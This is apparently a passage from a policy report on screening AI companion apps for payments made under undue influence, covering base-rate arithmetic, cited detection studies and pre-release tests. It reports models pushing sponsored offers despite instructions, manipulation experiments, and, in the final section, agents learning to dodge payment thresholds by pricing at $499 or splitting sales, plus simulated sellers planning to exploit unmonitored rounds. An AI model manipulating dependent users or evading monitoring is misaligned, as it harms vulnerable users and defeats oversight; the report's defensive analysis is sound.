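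Neither the operator nor the bank can run both screens well alone. The operator cannot tell whether $2,000 is a tenth of a user's savings or a thousandth, and the bank won't know that a chatbot recommended a payment unless the customer says so. A regulator normally has neither set of records, though it may have the power to demand both.

The bank could ask the operator whether a customer's conversations showed signs of dependence, and the operator could reply yes or no without either of them sharing records. Even this would tell the bank that its customer uses a companion app, so the customer should agree to the exchange in advance, as brokerage customers do when they name a trusted contact.

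### Why most flags would be wrong

In this invented example, an operator has 1,000,000 users, 1,000 of whom have made a payment under undue influence. The payment screen flags 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. When the operator adds the conversation screen, the two together flag 60% of the true cases and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Payment screen alone | Both screens |
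|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 800 | 600 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 400 |
| Other users flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 7% | About 38% |

The payment screen has a low error rate, but it produces about 12 false alarms for every true case because nearly all users are unaffected. The conversation screen removes nine in ten of these false alarms, but it also loses a quarter of the true cases the payment screen found. If each review takes an hour, the conversation screen cuts the work from about 10,800 hours to 1,600, or from roughly six full-time reviewers to one.

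The result depends heavily on the number of true cases, which nobody has measured. If there were only 100, the two screens would produce 60 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 6% of flags would be correct. If there were 10,000, about 86% would be correct. The calculation also assumes that most people who freely choose to spend heavily do not look dependent. If enthusiasts spend heavily and also talk to their companion all day, the conversation screen would clear far fewer of them.

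Automatic screening can produce far more false alarms than real cases. University College Dublin's *Protecting older adults against financial exploitation* describes the university's research on the accounts of about 5 million clients over 70 at a large financial institution. In about two and a half years, the institution's own system produced 19,395 alerts, of which analysts judged 74, or about one in 260, truly suspicious. The researchers' machine-learning model produced 8,340 alerts, which included 66 of the 74 cases and three that the analysts had missed. It more than halved the false alarms but missed eight known cases, and more than 99% of its alerts were still false.

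Nobody knows how many cases both systems missed. UCD cites estimates that 2.7% to 6.6% of older people are financially exploited each year. Even the lower rate would mean about 135,000 victims among 5 million people. Those estimates may be based on a broader definition, and much exploitation would not involve this institution. But the gap is so large that the alerts probably caught only a small share of cases.

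### What payment records can reveal

Bank records can contain signs of declining financial ability many years before anyone acts on them. In *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared 50,226 customers of a large British bank with 16,742 similar customers who had lost the capacity to manage their finances by the time someone registered a power of attorney for them. The customers who lost capacity had begun to spend more often on charity, insurance and household bills about ten years before the registration, and their financial errors became more common about two years before it.

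The study found these differences between groups and did not test whether they could identify individuals. In the last five years, the share of people paying for hotels was 9.6 percentage points lower in the group that lost capacity, but many people stop booking hotels for other reasons. The study also measured lost capacity, not undue influence.

The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes software that Carmel Dyer, Jason Burnett and their team trained on records from Texas adult protective services. The team used 80% of 8,800 confirmed elder abuse cases for training and the rest for testing. The software effectively identified financial exploitation and its subtypes. But every case involved some kind of confirmed abuse, so the results cannot show how many people who had not been abused the software would wrongly flag.

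### What conversations can reveal

Early research on detecting manipulation used dialogue from films and television because real examples are private. *MentalManip* (2024) labelled 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and found the language models of the time poorly suited to the task. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used 220 conversations from reality shows, covering 11 manipulation techniques. People in films and reality shows tend to manipulate each other more openly than a polite companion would. Both datasets also concern the manipulator's tactics, whereas the conversation screen has to detect the user's trust or dependence.

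*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It defined 14 signs of emotional overreliance, such as sharing one's private life, trusting the AI's personal advice and letting it settle emotional questions. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 10.5% showed evidence of harm. An operator that treated any single sign as dependence would therefore flag most companion users.

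Letting the AI settle emotional questions is probably the most useful of these signs for a test of undue influence, because it resembles following advice without checking it. It appeared in 13 of the 114 conversations. The researchers did not study whether any of these users paid for something on the AI's advice.

The researchers then used three AI models to detect the 14 signs, and at least one version of the detector met their standard for 12 of them. The detector failed completely on the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, which appeared only five times, and compulsively returning to the AI, which appeared only once. The first sign would be especially valuable to a court because it suggests that the user has no other advisers.

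The accuracy figures also come from an easier test than an operator would face. Nguyen and colleagues gave the detectors one true example for every four others, while real conversations contain far fewer. Suppose a detector found 90% of the true examples in that test and 90% of its flags were right. It would have wrongly flagged 2.5% of the other examples. Users let the AI settle an emotional question in just 87 of the 12,726 messages they sent. At the same error rates, only about one in five flags across the whole collection would be right. The real figure might be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other examples difficult.

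Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, showed that screening in stages can work at an operator's scale. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest for signs including attachment, dependency and vulnerability. In a check against human labels, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. On a four-level scale, the larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time.

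About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be more than 300,000, far too many for people to review. Starting with unusual payments would make the number manageable. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so their method could not follow one user's growing dependence over several months. To do that, an operator would need to link each user's conversations, which is more intrusive.

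### Testing an agent before release

An operator could also test an agent before anyone pays it. The test would need simulated users who depend on the agent, an offer the operator profits from, and a count of how often the agent solicits a purchase. No published benchmark appears to combine all three.

Most tests of companion chatbots don't include an attempt to sell the user something. *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) includes manipulative engagement among its 100 prompts, but each conversation lasts only one round, so the simulated user has no time to become dependent. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses longer conversations with a simulated user trained on real users' messages, and what this user discloses depends partly on how the agent behaves. *CompanionBench*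 would be a good basis for a sales test if someone added an offer and a history of the user following the agent's advice.

The flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues include offers that profit the operator, but they vary the user's wealth and not their dependence. When a user asked to book a particular flight, Grok 4.1 brought up a sponsored alternative every time and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. Telling a model to serve only the customer did not always help. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Newer models have since replaced them, but the result is a good reason to test how an agent behaves instead of relying on its instructions.

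A combined test could use pairs of simulated users who are identical except that one depends on the agent. Each user would have 50 sessions with the agent, which would have a $2,000 plan to sell. The testers would count unprompted offers, offers repeated after a refusal, and offers made while the user was distressed. If the agent made 30 unprompted offers across 100 independent users and 90 across 100 dependent users, the extra 60 would show that it was selling harder to the people least able to refuse. Before release, the operator could set limits on both the total and the difference.

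Simulated users, however, are unreliable substitutes for real buyers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Telling the model that it could lose interest barely helped.

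Testers should therefore count what the agent does and give little weight to whether the simulated user buys. Even this count could be too high, because a simulated user who stays in the conversation gives the agent more chances to sell. Nobody has yet checked whether simulated dependent users behave like real ones.

Tests with real people measure the effect of the agent's messages more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, the model secretly promoted one of two invented funds before participants divided an imaginary sum between them. Participants could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. More people staked the bonus after talking to the model than after reading biased information cards.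 Explicitly telling the model to use manipulative tactics did not significantly change the result.

In the experiments on public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so and 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. But it was not reliably more persuasive when it used these tactics more often. A low count of solicitations or manipulative messages would therefore be good evidence that an agent is not pushy, but weak evidence that a dependent user could refuse it. Operators cannot ethically make people dependent to test this, so they would still have to monitor the agent after release.

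Testers also need to examine the whole app. In Replika, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), the companion's avatar appears behind the subscription screen and reacts warmly when the user buys something for it. A test limited to the chat would miss this. A shopping agent could also steer a user with the questions it asks, without making an offer that a test could count. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* studies this possibility.

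### Privacy and false alarms about older users

The conversation screen would search some of the most intimate records a company holds. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors locally to avoid sending the donated conversations to an outside AI company. An operator already has its users' conversations, but storing them is different from searching them for grief and loneliness. At the invented rates above, the payment screen would exclude about 99% of users from that search. The operator could also show reviewers only the passages near the purchase and delete the result if they found nothing wrong.

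A dependence score would be useful to a dishonest sales team. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) argues that companion platforms are well placed to exploit the needs users bring to them. An operator should therefore keep its screening results away from the staff and software that choose offers, and a regulator should be able to check that it does.

Screening payments can also become more intrusive as developers look for better signals. *Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling* (2026) combines transactions with records of whether patients take their medication. This could help someone whose judgement varies with treatment, but a bank would need to know a lot about a customer's health to use it.

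UCD describes a model that uses age, gender and net worth. Using age may make a model more accurate, but it can also lead a bank to treat capable older customers as unable to manage their own money. An acceptable overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 200,000 of the operator's million users are over 70, and the payment screen wrongly flags 3% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate of false alarms is 1%, but 6,000 of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged are over 70.

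The operator should measure false alarms separately for each age group and compare each user's payments with their own past spending. A screen that ignores age would be better at detecting undue influence on a lonely 40-year-old, but some older people would lose protection, so the operator should also check how many true cases it misses. When the screen flags a purchase, the operator should first ask the user about it privately rather than block the payment.

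### Operators and agents that avoid detection

An operator that screens its own sales loses money whenever it finds a problem. It may also create evidence against itself, because one factor in California's definition of undue influence is whether the influencer knew about the victim's vulnerability. The operator could limit both the losses and the evidence by setting its thresholds for flagging sales too high or by not screening at all.

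User satisfaction is a poor substitute for screening. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might lead people to adopt false beliefs or hand over important judgements and decisions to the AI. An operator that trained its agent to earn good ratings could make it more likely to encourage dependence, and the higher ratings would look like an improvement in the product.

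Correcting the agent's messages does not remove the operator's reason to sell. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this point about companies that profit from keeping users engaged, since they still control the product and have the same conflict of interest in every later decision. The paper proposes independent review of how developers train and test their systems, with written reasons for choices that put engagement ahead of users' interests. The same review could cover sales targets and screening thresholds.

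An outside reviewer also needs to look at sales that the operator did not flag. In the example with two screens, 400 true cases remain among roughly 998,000 unflagged users, or about one in 2,500. A random sample of 1,000 users would probably contain none of them, and the operator might wrongly conclude that its screen missed nothing. The reviewer should instead draw most of the sample from users who came close to a threshold, and the rest at random from everyone else.

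The agent may learn to avoid the screen without anyone telling it to. If the operator rewards it for revenue and flags purchases above $500, the agent could find that $499 offers succeed more often. It could also split one large sale into many small ones.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) provides some evidence that AI sellers can find weak points in supervision. The researchers probed the intentions of sellers in a simulated market, without having told them to exploit anything. All the sellers planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them, and about 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers had enough information to monitor them. The study simulated reputation among traders, so it does not show that companion chatbots now avoid payment thresholds.

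An operator can make evasion harder by adding up payments over time, changing the thresholds and keeping them out of the agent's instructions. The operator should not train the agent to avoid flags, because the agent could learn to hide the pattern instead of changing how it sells. A regulator can look for an unusual cluster of sales just below a threshold. If an app sold 40 items at $501 to $520 in the month before a $500 limit took effect, and 600 at $480 to $499 in the month after, the regulator would have good reason to read the conversations behind those sales.
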